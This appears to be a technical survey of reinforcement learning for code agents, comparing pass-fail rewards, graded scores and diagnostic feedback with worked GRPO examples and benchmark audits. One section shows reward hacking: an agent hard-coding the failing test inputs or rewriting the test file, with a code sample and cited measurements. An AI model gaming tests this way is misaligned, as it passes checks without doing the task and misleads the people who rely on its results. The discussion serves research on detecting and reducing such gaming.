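# Pass-fail signals and diagnostic feedback in training code agents

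## What a verifier can tell a code agent

A code agent is a language model that writes software and can act on the results of running it. Depending on the setup, it opens files, issues commands, and edits and reruns its work before submitting a result. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Code suits these methods because a computer can run a program and compare its output with a known answer, without a person reading the code. Unit tests are small checks that each pair an input with its correct output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on their results as a standard recipe for improving language models at programming.

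A verifier is whatever judges an agent's attempt, such as a test suite, a compiler, a proof checker or a second model. Running a test suite can show which tests failed, on what input, and with what wrong result, but training often uses only one bit of this information, whether every test passed. Whether using the rest would help, and what drawbacks it might have, depends on how the training works.

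### The training loop

Training starts with a task, which consists of a description of what to build and a way to check the result. The model makes one complete attempt, from the prompt to the submitted code, which papers often call a rollout. Researchers call the model a policy in this role because they treat it as a probability distribution over what to write next. The training system executes the code, the verifier turns the outcome into feedback, and an optimizer uses the feedback to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

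*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, used for a model that Amazon trained from publicly available components. In the stage for contest-style programming, each round starts with 128 problems, and the model writes 64 attempts at each, for a total of 8,192 programs. The system runs each program on at most 50 tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. It records a 1 if the program passes every test and a 0 if it fails any. After scoring the programs, the system updates the model's weights eight times. The model makes many attempts at each problem because several popular training methods learn by comparing attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for instance, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem.

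A later stage of the same recipe trains the model to work through a terminal, where one attempt can run to hundreds of commands before the tests return a result. Each result therefore takes much more computation, and some attempts end for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a sandbox that fails to start. Chang and colleagues discard those attempts instead of scoring them 0, since a 0 would train the model to avoid code that may have been correct.

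*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building tests from pull requests, the code changes that programmers propose to shared projects. The pipeline splits an accepted change into the fix and the tests that came with it, restores the project to its broken state, and keeps the resulting verifier only if it fails the broken version and passes the repaired one. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes another method, in which models write many candidate tests and a majority vote selects among them.

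Neither procedure guarantees that the tests match what the person who set the task wanted. The Qwen Team regards every verifier as a proxy for human intent that can be wrong in two ways, by rejecting a correct program or by passing an incorrect one. The second error rewards the model for bad code. Even a correct verdict covers only part of what people want from software. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that a program can meet its functional requirements and still contain security flaws or be hard to understand.

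### One bug, four messages

Suppose the task is to write a function that merges intervals. It receives a list of pairs, each a start and an end, and must join any that overlap or touch. Given [1, 4] and [2, 6] it should return [1, 6]. Given [1, 3] and [3, 5], which share only the endpoint 3, it should return [1, 5]. The agent submits this:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
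        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The code is missing one character. The comparison in the fourth line should be "less than or equal to", and without the equals sign the function leaves touching intervals separate. It passes seven of the verifier's ten tests. Those seven include intervals that overlap, lie apart or arrive out of order, but none that merely touch. The three tests it fails all contain touching intervals. A verifier could return any of four messages about this attempt.

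| Kind of message | What it contains here |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 0 |
| Graded score | 7/10 |
| Diagnostic output | Input [[1, 3], [3, 5]]; expected 1, 5; got [[1, 3], [3, 5]] |
| Critique | "Line 4 uses < where it needs <=, so an interval that starts exactly where the last one ends stays separate." |

Li and colleagues define the two rewards exactly. For a task with K tests, let sₖ be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K. The pass-fail reward is 1 when r equals 1 and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is r itself. The interval function therefore gets a pass-rate reward of 0.7 but a pass-fail reward of 0, the same as an empty file would get.

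With ten tests, the pass rate has eleven possible values, so it can carry at most about 3.5 bits, compared with at most one for the pass-fail verdict. That is still too little to identify the bug, since a function that treated shared endpoints correctly but never sorted its input might also score 7/10. A graded score can also reward things other than passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, raises the score to 0.4 if it runs without an error and to 0.6 if it prints any output, and awards the last 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. A version of the interval program that printed its answers would get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 with the same mistake.

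Diagnostic output is text that comes from compiling or running the code, and what it can contain depends first on what the verifier checks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses messages modeled on those of the practice site LeetCode. One example gives the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it occurred and the last input the program received. The interval function never crashes, so its message has no error type or line number, only a case where the result was wrong. A compiler or syntax checker used as the sole verifier would report no error.

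The failing case narrows the search considerably, but the agent still has to work out the cause. A critique supplies the cause, and this one also supplies the repair. But unlike the other three messages, a critique is a judgment, and the person or model writing it can blame the wrong line. A message further down the table therefore won't necessarily help more than the one above it. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how bare verdicts, raw verifier output and model-written critiques helped with revision. They found that the value of the more informative kinds depended on the benchmark and on the model doing the revising.

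### Where the message goes

Descriptions of training methods often blur the distinction between what a message contains and where it goes. A message can serve as a reward, in which case it must be a number. The model never reads this number, which enters the formula that changes the weights and raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote. The 0 for the interval function counts against the whole attempt, including the seven lines that contain no mistake.

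A message can also go into the agent's context, the text the model has in front of it when it writes its next draft. The model can then read the failing case from the table and revise line 4 immediately, but its weights do not change. Yen and colleagues measure this use without any training. They give a model up to K tries at a problem and add feedback on each failure to its context. Unless the agent saves notes somewhere, it will be just as likely to write "<" in the next interval problem.

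Feedback can also help set the training target. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and the target is the prediction the model should have made. A simple method collects the corrected programs that a model writes after reading error messages, then trains the model to produce such programs from the task description alone. Hübotter and colleagues use self-distillation, which doesn't require the model to write a corrected program. They train the model to predict what it would have written if it had seen the feedback first. For the interval function, such a method could in principle single out the faulty comparison and leave the rest of the program nearly unchanged.

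Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a coding agent that uses text in two ways. While the agent repairs a bug, test traces and error messages guide its revisions within that one episode. Later, its successful and failed attempts become training data, and what it learns from them persists in every future task. The researchers conclude that the same feedback can have quite different effects depending on when the system uses it.

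A single method can also give the model detailed diagnostics while the optimizer receives an essentially pass-fail reward. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models on competitive programming problems with up to three drafts per attempt. If a draft fails any of the problem's public tests, the system adds the failed cases and any error messages to the conversation, and the model tries again. When the attempt ends, the reward is +1 if the final program passes all public and private tests and −1 if it does not, apart from a small deduction for drafts without valid code and a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

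Chang and colleagues do the same in their terminal stage. After each command, the agent can read the printed output, error output and exit code, while the reward is 1.0 if the tests pass at the end and 0.0 otherwise. Their contest stage uses the same two-valued reward but returns no text. Both stages therefore count as training on pass-fail signals, although the agent receives diagnostic output throughout the terminal stage. An experiment that compares "pass-fail" with "rich" feedback is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reward changed or the text the agent reads.

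### Passing the tests without doing the task

A finite set of tests cannot cover every input, so researchers usually divide the tests into visible ones, whose contents or results reach the agent, and hidden ones, which they withhold to check its work. For each contest problem, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) withholds a random 30 percent of the tests, up to ten, and leaves the others in a file the agent can open. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) divides tests by content. For a database program, the visible tests exercise each type of query by itself, and the hidden tests combine query types.

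Gehring and colleagues keep their private tests out of the conversation, so the model cannot copy the answers, but these tests help set the reward and so still shape what the model learns. Only tests not used in training provide an independent check on the model.

Now suppose that the seven tests without touching intervals are visible and the other three are hidden. The function above passes all seven visible tests and fails the three hidden ones. This is test overfitting, where code satisfies the visible tests but is too narrow for the hidden ones. It involves no attempt to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which a program mishandled overlapping periods of time but passed its visible tests because none of them contained an overlap.

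Suppose instead that all ten tests are visible, and that the agent, after reading the failing case, leaves line 4 alone and adds this at the top of the function:

```python
    if intervals == [[1, 3], [3, 5]]:
        return [[1, 5]]
```

With two more such exceptions for the other failing inputs, the function passes all ten tests, but it still cannot merge [2, 6] with [6, 9]. Passing the tests in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called gaming the verifier, or reward hacking. The agent could also do this by rewriting the test file to accept any answer.

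A new hidden test with touching intervals would fail both programs, so the test result alone cannot distinguish them. The programs differ in how they passed the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues therefore do not count a visible pass with a hidden failure as evidence of reward hacking by itself, and have a second model inspect the code for copied test values. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, which would include the misplaced "<". The narrower definition is more useful for judging feedback because the remedies differ. Better test coverage would expose the misplaced "<", but an agent that can edit the test file can defeat a larger suite as easily as a small one.

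Some real cases are harder to classify. Gabor and colleagues found honest solutions that failed a single hidden test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. They also found three programs by the agent Claude Code that passed every test, including the hidden ones, with a heuristic shortcut that did not solve the general problem. They place such shortcuts in a gray area between cheating and a best effort.

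The agent could write its exception because the diagnostic output contained the failing input and the expected answer. If it had received only a 0 and could not open the test file, it would have had nothing to copy. But withholding detail does not fully prevent overfitting. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a study of automated repairs to real software projects, found that the overfitting rate stayed high even when the model received only a pass-fail flag.

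After the same brief feedback about [1, 3] and [3, 5], an agent might therefore make the right repair in one step, write a patch that covers too few cases, or hard-code an answer. Comparing types of feedback requires measures that distinguish these outcomes. Sample efficiency is the number of attempts a method needs to reach a given accuracy, where fewer is better. Generalization is how well the resulting code performs on tests the agent has never seen. The rate of gaming is how often the agent passes without doing the task. A method can improve sample efficiency while generalizing worse or gaming more often.

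## Training on one bit per attempt

A pass-fail reward is a 1 or a 0, and the optimizer has to turn that number into changes to billions of weights, usually with a policy gradient. Because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, the optimizer can calculate how to change each weight to make a particular attempt more likely. It does this for each attempt, multiplies each result by the attempt's reward, averages the results, and moves the weights in that direction.

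With rewards of 1 and 0 alone, a failed attempt would have no effect. Policy-gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on that task, from each attempt's reward to get its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but makes them less noisy.

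Some methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts at the same task. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

### One pass in sixteen

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the interval function. One attempt contains the correct "<=" and passes all ten tests, while the other 15 contain "<" and fail. The group mean is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1 × 15)/16, or about 0.242. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87. Each failure gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26, so the 16 advantages sum to zero.

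GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In the passing program, the corrected comparison and the return statement both get +3.87.

Comparing attempts can still locate the bug. If all 16 programs have the same length and are identical up to the faulty comparison operator, each shared token receives +3.87 once and −0.26 fifteen times, which adds up to zero. The first net change occurs where the programs diverge, making "<=" more likely and "<" less likely. Real attempts also differ in other ways, such as variable names, comments and the choice of algorithm. The update then also reinforces the passing program's incidental choices, and these effects average out only over many groups.

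Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the combined update. If k of G attempts pass, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction of the passes and that of the failures. The multiplier is 0.24 for one pass in 16 and peaks at 0.5 for eight. Other things being equal, a group with one pass therefore produces a smaller update than an evenly split group, but that pass supplies the entire positive side of the update, which is risky if it happened by luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the rarer a pass is within its group, the more weight GRPO gives it, whether it came from sound reasoning or chance.

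A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which reduces the relative weight of very hard and very easy tasks. Bay and Yearick compared it with GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each represented by a single adjustable success probability. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. The simulation contained no language model and no lucky passes, so it shows the benefit of GRPO's extra weight on hard tasks but not its main drawback.

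### When every attempt gets the same verdict

If all 16 attempts fail, the group mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Every advantage is also 0 if all 16 pass, because each reward equals the mean. In both cases the task contributes nothing to the update, although the system has used compute on 16 attempts.

Let p be the probability that one attempt passes. All G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group carries a signal with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.01 and G = 16, this is about 15 percent. With 64 attempts, the number Chang and colleagues used in their contest stage, it rises to 47 percent.

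| Chance that one attempt passes | Group of 16 carries a signal | Group of 64 carries a signal | Entropy of one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 0.01 bits |

Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had tried each problem 64 times. They calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would carry no signal, as would 32 percent of groups of 16. In the logs of an actual GRPO run on mathematics problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups without signal in 59 percent of training steps. The share rose from 54 percent early in the run to 62 percent late in it.

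The share can rise over time even as the model improves. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it rose because the model had mastered more tasks, and the resulting all-pass groups wasted computation but didn't hold the model back. Groups in which every attempt fails are a more serious problem because they occur on tasks the model hasn't learned yet. Li and colleagues trained a model on 3,521 programming problems with a pass-fail reward and 16 attempts per problem. When they checked its results on those problems, about 23 percent had no passing program among the samples. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that training checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems tend to perform worse, although a weaker model would also fail more problems for other reasons.

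One remedy, used in the DAPO method, is to discard groups without signal and sample others until the batch is full. In the simulation, this gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. It doesn't help with tasks the model never solves. Developers can instead choose easier tasks, or first train the model on examples of similar work until it passes occasionally. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, gives the need for occasional passes as a main reason developers put so much effort into the training stage just before reinforcement learning.

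### At most one bit

The last column of the table gives the entropy of the verdict, which is the average information it carries for someone who already knows p. The formula is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives exactly one bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and a failure carries 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) turns this into a limit on what a policy gradient can learn. The update from one attempt is the advantage multiplied by the direction that would make the attempt more likely. The direction depends on what the model wrote, so if the model wrote it without any information from the verifier, only the advantage can carry information about what the verifier rewards. With a pass-fail reward, the update therefore carries at most one bit of that information per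 attempt. GRPO's advantages take more than two values, but the G verdicts in a group determine all of them, so a group still yields at most G bits.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, used the argument to predict that reinforcement learning would need to adjust very few parameters. In one experiment, it trained a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or at most 320,000 bits. Training an add-on of about three million parameters worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's own. This result is consistent with the limit of one bit per attempt, though a small add-on could also suffice for other reasons.

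Correct answers provide far more information than pass-fail verdicts. For a one-token answer that the model has probability p of getting right, the essay *Bits per sample* puts the information at −log p. A model with a 1 percent chance of answering correctly therefore gains 6.6 bits from seeing the answer, about 80 times the average from a pass-fail verdict. The gap is widest on the tasks where the model has the most to learn. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, every token can provide information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates a maximum of 16 bits per token at the start and a few bits later on.

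Thinking Machines notes that this limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a method that also trained the model to predict what it observes could extract more from each attempt. The argument for the limit also depends on the attempt being independent of the verifier, which is true when a model submits a program without running it. An agent that reads test results halfway through writes code that already reflects those tests, so its updates can carry more information than the final bit.

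### Credit in long sessions

A software agent's attempt is much longer than the interval function. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes sessions of 10 to more than 100 turns, often with over 100,000 tokens. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment. If a failed attempt gets only one reward at the end, a wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

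As a result, training can reinforce redundant actions that happened to occur in a successful session and suppress useful ones in a failed session, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains. Comparing attempts helps less here than it did with the interval function, because two sessions may open different files at the second turn and have little in common after that, so few shared steps cancel out.

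In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained an agent on 1,952 Python repair tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. One version received only the final verdict and a penalty for malformed commands. Another also received credit for individual steps. To calculate this credit, the system repeated each code change in a separate sandbox and ran the tests. A step gained credit if it repaired a failing test or opened a file relevant to the fix, and lost credit if it broke something that had worked.

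| Training | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.6% | 79.6 |
| Final verdict only | 59.4% | 115.5 |
| Final verdict and step credit | 63.8% | 81.8 |

Training on the final verdict alone improved the agent but also made its sessions about 45 percent longer, as one would expect if training had reinforced redundant steps along with useful ones. Step credit removed nearly all the extra length, and the agent solved more tasks. However, step credit also used information beyond the final verdict, namely the results of individual tests and a list of relevant files. The experiment therefore shows that training on one bit leaves room for improvement in long sessions, but it doesn't separate the effect of better-placed credit from that of the added information.

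### Many correct programs, one score

A model that always passes can still have learned something undesirable, such as always writing the same program when several are correct. For example, one correct way to merge intervals is to sort the list and sweep through it, and another is to insert each interval into a list that is already merged. A model that always uses the first method has an average reward of 1, and so does a model that uses both.

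*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves in general that any policy producing only correct outputs attains the maximum reward, however repetitive it is. The reward therefore does nothing to preserve variety. Many training setups add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dymetman also proves that, as this penalty shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its incorrect outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. If the starting model wrote three correct sorting solutions for every correct insertion solution, the ratio would stay at three to one.

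This second proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution of outputs, which real models can't. Dymetman argues that in real models a weak penalty tends to concentrate probability on a few correct outputs, because repeating one answer is easier to learn than reproducing the whole mixture. Dymetman has not proved this but supports it with a toy experiment, in which the model could produce 27 sequences, nine of them correct. With a weak penalty, it put 97 percent of its probability on one sequence.

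Loss of variety can also slow later learning. If 16 attempts at a hard problem are nearly identical, they will probably all fail and provide no training signal. A graded score wouldn't fix the loss of variety, because it also gives every fully correct program the same top mark.

### Why developers still use it

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers an explanation of why pass-fail training works despite these limits. A verdict supplies at most one bit, but that bit concerns exactly what the developer wants. Pretraining supplies many more bits, most of which concern details of the text that have little to do with completing a task. A model that has already learned to program from pretraining may need only a small adjustment, for which a modest number of relevant bits is enough. According to the essay, though, the same method could not teach a model language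 from scratch.

A pass-fail reward also gives the model no partial score to accumulate, such as the 0.6 that SecureCodeRL gives any program that runs and prints something. Li and colleagues found that the share of tests a program passes is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct, and that rewarding this share did not reliably improve on the pass-fail reward.

The verdict also takes little compute, because no second model has to judge the work and the system can stop at the first failed test. In Cui and colleagues' training run, the final tests took an average of 8.9 seconds per attempt, compared with 327 seconds for the model to generate its side of the session.

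### When the bit is wrong

The argument that one well-aimed bit is enough holds only if the verdict is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the verdict can be wrong even on carefully reviewed tasks. Three software engineers had checked each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In a later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of these tasks.

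The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the task description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behavior can run. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

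OpenAI selected these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. The flawed tasks it found still make up about 16 percent of all 500, and the tasks it did not audit may contain more. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30 percent of the tasks in that set were flawed too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

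Both sets are for evaluation, but developers build training tasks from pull requests in much the same way, and in training a wrong verdict changes the model's weights. Suppose that 16 attempts all fix the pylint problem but none uses the expected name. All of them fail, and only the computation is wasted. If one attempt does use the name, it gets +3.87 and the 15 other correct solutions get −0.26 each. The update then favors guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI found signs of such memory in GPT-5.2. While working on a task from the web framework Django whose tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, the model recalled from the project's release notes that a parameter of that name had appeared in about that version.

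A pass-fail reward contains no information about such flaws in the tests. For the pylint task, the last line of the test output is an error showing that Python cannot import `get_annotation`. An engineer who compared this error with the task description could see that the test was at fault, but the reward from the same run is only a 0.

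## Partial credit and graded scores

The simplest way to add information to training is to keep the reward a single number but let it take more than two values. A group of failed attempts can then produce an update, as long as their scores differ. Developers have used such rewards for years, with mixed results.

### Early graded rewards

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters on contest-style problems, using four reward levels. A program scored −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. The interval function would get −0.3, the same score as a program that failed all ten tests.

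The method then subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at every step. If the baseline does not compile, the interval function's adjusted reward is −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so training makes the function more likely despite its bug.

A smaller model, the critic, distributes this credit over the tokens. It learns to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. After each token, the probability the critic assigns to the actual outcome becomes that token's weight. If a faulty "<" makes a program fail a test, the weight would ideally jump at that token.

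On the APPS set of programming problems, the starting model solved 2.00 percent on its first try, and further training on correct programs alone lowered this to 1.50 percent. Training with the four levels but without the critic recovered little of the loss, reaching 1.62 percent. Training with the critic as well raised the result to 2.20 percent, so most of the benefit came from the critic's weights.

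*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the error message to locate the fault. If a program divides by zero or uses an undefined name, an extra penalty applies only to the line that raised the error. For a timeout, it applies to the whole program. *RLTF* also adds a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × the share of tests passed, which would give the interval function 0.61.

A model trained only on correct programs solved 1.30 percent of the APPS test problems. Adding the four levels raised this to 1.37 percent, adding the line penalties raised it to 1.41, and adding the share of tests raised it to 1.45. The last increase is about two problems in 5,000. In a related analysis, training reduced crashes but increased the proportion of programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Liu and colleagues concluded that their feedback worked better on compiler and runtime errors than on logic errors.

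*SecureCodeRL* adds a level for programs that print something, because about a quarter of the failures in its preliminary benchmark had no output. The table compares its scores with the four levels from 2022.

| Outcome | Four-level reward (2022) | Staged reward (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Valid syntax, but crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 |
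| Prints output but passes no test | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes 7 of 10 tests | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| Passes all tests | +1.0 | 1.0 |

The older scheme's largest gap in score is between a full pass and the result just below it. The newer scheme gives more of its credit for the earlier stages. A pilot on 20 problems offers little evidence about whether this helps. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 percent of the problems, up from 45 percent before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one problem. The pilot had no pass-fail version for comparison.

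### Pass rates against pass-fail rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models on problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, changing only the reward between runs, a comparison the earlier work lacked. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem, or about 786,000 programs. They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

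The table gives results on 403 problems held out of training. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, pass-fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass-fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
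| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward was never more than 0.3 points ahead at pass@1, and was about two points behind at pass@16 in every comparison. Two points is about eight problems, and all four comparisons used the same test set, so this is weak evidence that pass-rate rewards do harm. It is better evidence that they bring no large gain in this setting. Li and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each reward, so the pass-rate reward might do somewhat better with tuning.

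The two rewards also led to nearly the same set of solved problems. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, the two runs agreed on 97 percent of the 3,521 training problems. The pass-fail run solved 52 problems that the pass-rate run did not, and the pass-rate run solved 45 that the pass-fail run did not. If partial credit had let the model solve problems that were too hard under a pass-fail reward, the second number should have been much larger.

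Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO, but the pass-fail run caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO, perhaps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Suppose 15 attempts at the interval function pass seven tests and one passes eight. GRPO gives the attempt that passes eight an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give a single correct program among 15 failures under a pass-fail reward. RLOO would give the first 0.1 and the second 1.

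Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model. One gave more weight to difficult tests and reached 40.4 percent at pass@1 and 55.3 percent at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the pass-fail reward for the rest. It reached 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost the same as using the pass-fail reward throughout.

### High scores for the wrong program

A program can pass most of the tests and still be far from correct. Suppose one attempt at the interval task marks every whole number that an interval covers, then returns each unbroken run of marked numbers. It handles touching intervals correctly and passes nine of the ten tests, failing only on [1, 2] and [3, 4], which it joins because 2 and 3 are consecutive. The method also cannot handle fractions, so a proper fix requires a different method.

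Another attempt sorts the intervals, sweeps through them and uses the correct "<=". But its return statement is indented one level too far, so the function stops after the first interval. It passes only the three tests in which that interval contains all the others. Deleting four spaces would make it correct, yet its pass rate is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the shortcut.

Now suppose a group of 16 contains these two kinds of program along with the original function:

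| Attempt | Number in group | Tests passed | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks covered numbers | 4 | 9 of 10 | +1.15 |
| Sorts and sweeps, with "<" | 8 | 7 of 10 | +0.23 |
| Sorts and sweeps, with "<=", but returns too early | 4 | 3 of 10 | −1.61 |

Twelve of the programs use the right general method. Eight of them push the model toward that method and four push the model away from it, for a total of 8 × 0.23 − 4 × 1.61, or about −4.6, so the net update favors the shortcut. The update also penalizes the correct "<=", which in this group appears only in the lowest-scoring sweeps. A pass-fail reward would leave the model unchanged.

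Li and colleagues looked for this effect in an early checkpoint of their pass-rate training. If tests for the same problem usually passed or failed together, the pass rate would be almost a pass-fail signal. They first ruled this out by finding that 77.5 percent of groups with any difference in reward contained at least three distinct scores. They then examined the direction in which the reward moved the model.

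They took 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 attempts passed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update from the failed attempts and measured how much more likely the model became to write that solution. The change was close to zero. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the same kind of update made the original solution noticeably more likely, under either reward. When they applied the failed attempts one at a time, they found that in many groups some attempts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, which explains why the combined change was so small.

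In one example, the task is to replace each entry of a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplies everything together and then divides by each entry. It passes 84 percent of the tests before the numbers become so large that it runs out of time. A second program, which has a logical error but is closer to a correct solution, scores lower.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with the correct one and sort them into near misses and deeply flawed programs, such as those using the wrong algorithm. In 36.5 percent of the 318 problems with both kinds, the highest-scoring deeply flawed program outscored the highest-scoring near miss. This rate stayed between 29 and 37 percent when they changed the judge's instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge. In 57 percent of all 392 problems, at least one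 deeply flawed program had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. That figure depended much more on the judge and fell to about 22 percent in some versions.

The pass rate therefore has some value as a guide, since near misses did at least as well in most of the comparisons, but its errors are common enough to weaken the update. The measurement tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it does not show whether an update makes other correct programs more likely. Such an effect might help explain the faster start under GRPO.

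### When the model never passes

The strongest results for partial credit come from tasks on which a pass-fail reward provides no signal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such tasks from Manufactoria, a game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions before. In one family, with 742 training puzzles, the program had to accept tapes that contained a given color sequence. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them in 128 attempts each.

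Training with a pass-fail reward made no progress, as expected. With the pass rate as the reward, the score rose for about 100 updates and then leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then switched a model first trained on the pass rate to the pass-fail reward. Fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed for about 450 more updates, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

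Partial credit made full passes just common enough for the pass-fail reward to work, though partial credit alone did not teach the model to solve the puzzles. The same two-stage method gave Li and colleagues no advantage, but their models already produced some passing programs for most of the training problems, so a pass-fail reward could work from the start.

The puzzles also had more in common with one another than the contest problems did. All 742 puzzles called for the same basic strategy, and a solution to one could help with the rest, while contest problems need many different algorithms. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on a large mixed collection returns to any one hard problem too rarely for this kind of breakthrough.

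The method also failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where the pass rate rose a little and then stalled with no full passes. Training on easier puzzles was another way to get started. Training on color-pattern puzzles led to success on the original family, but training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

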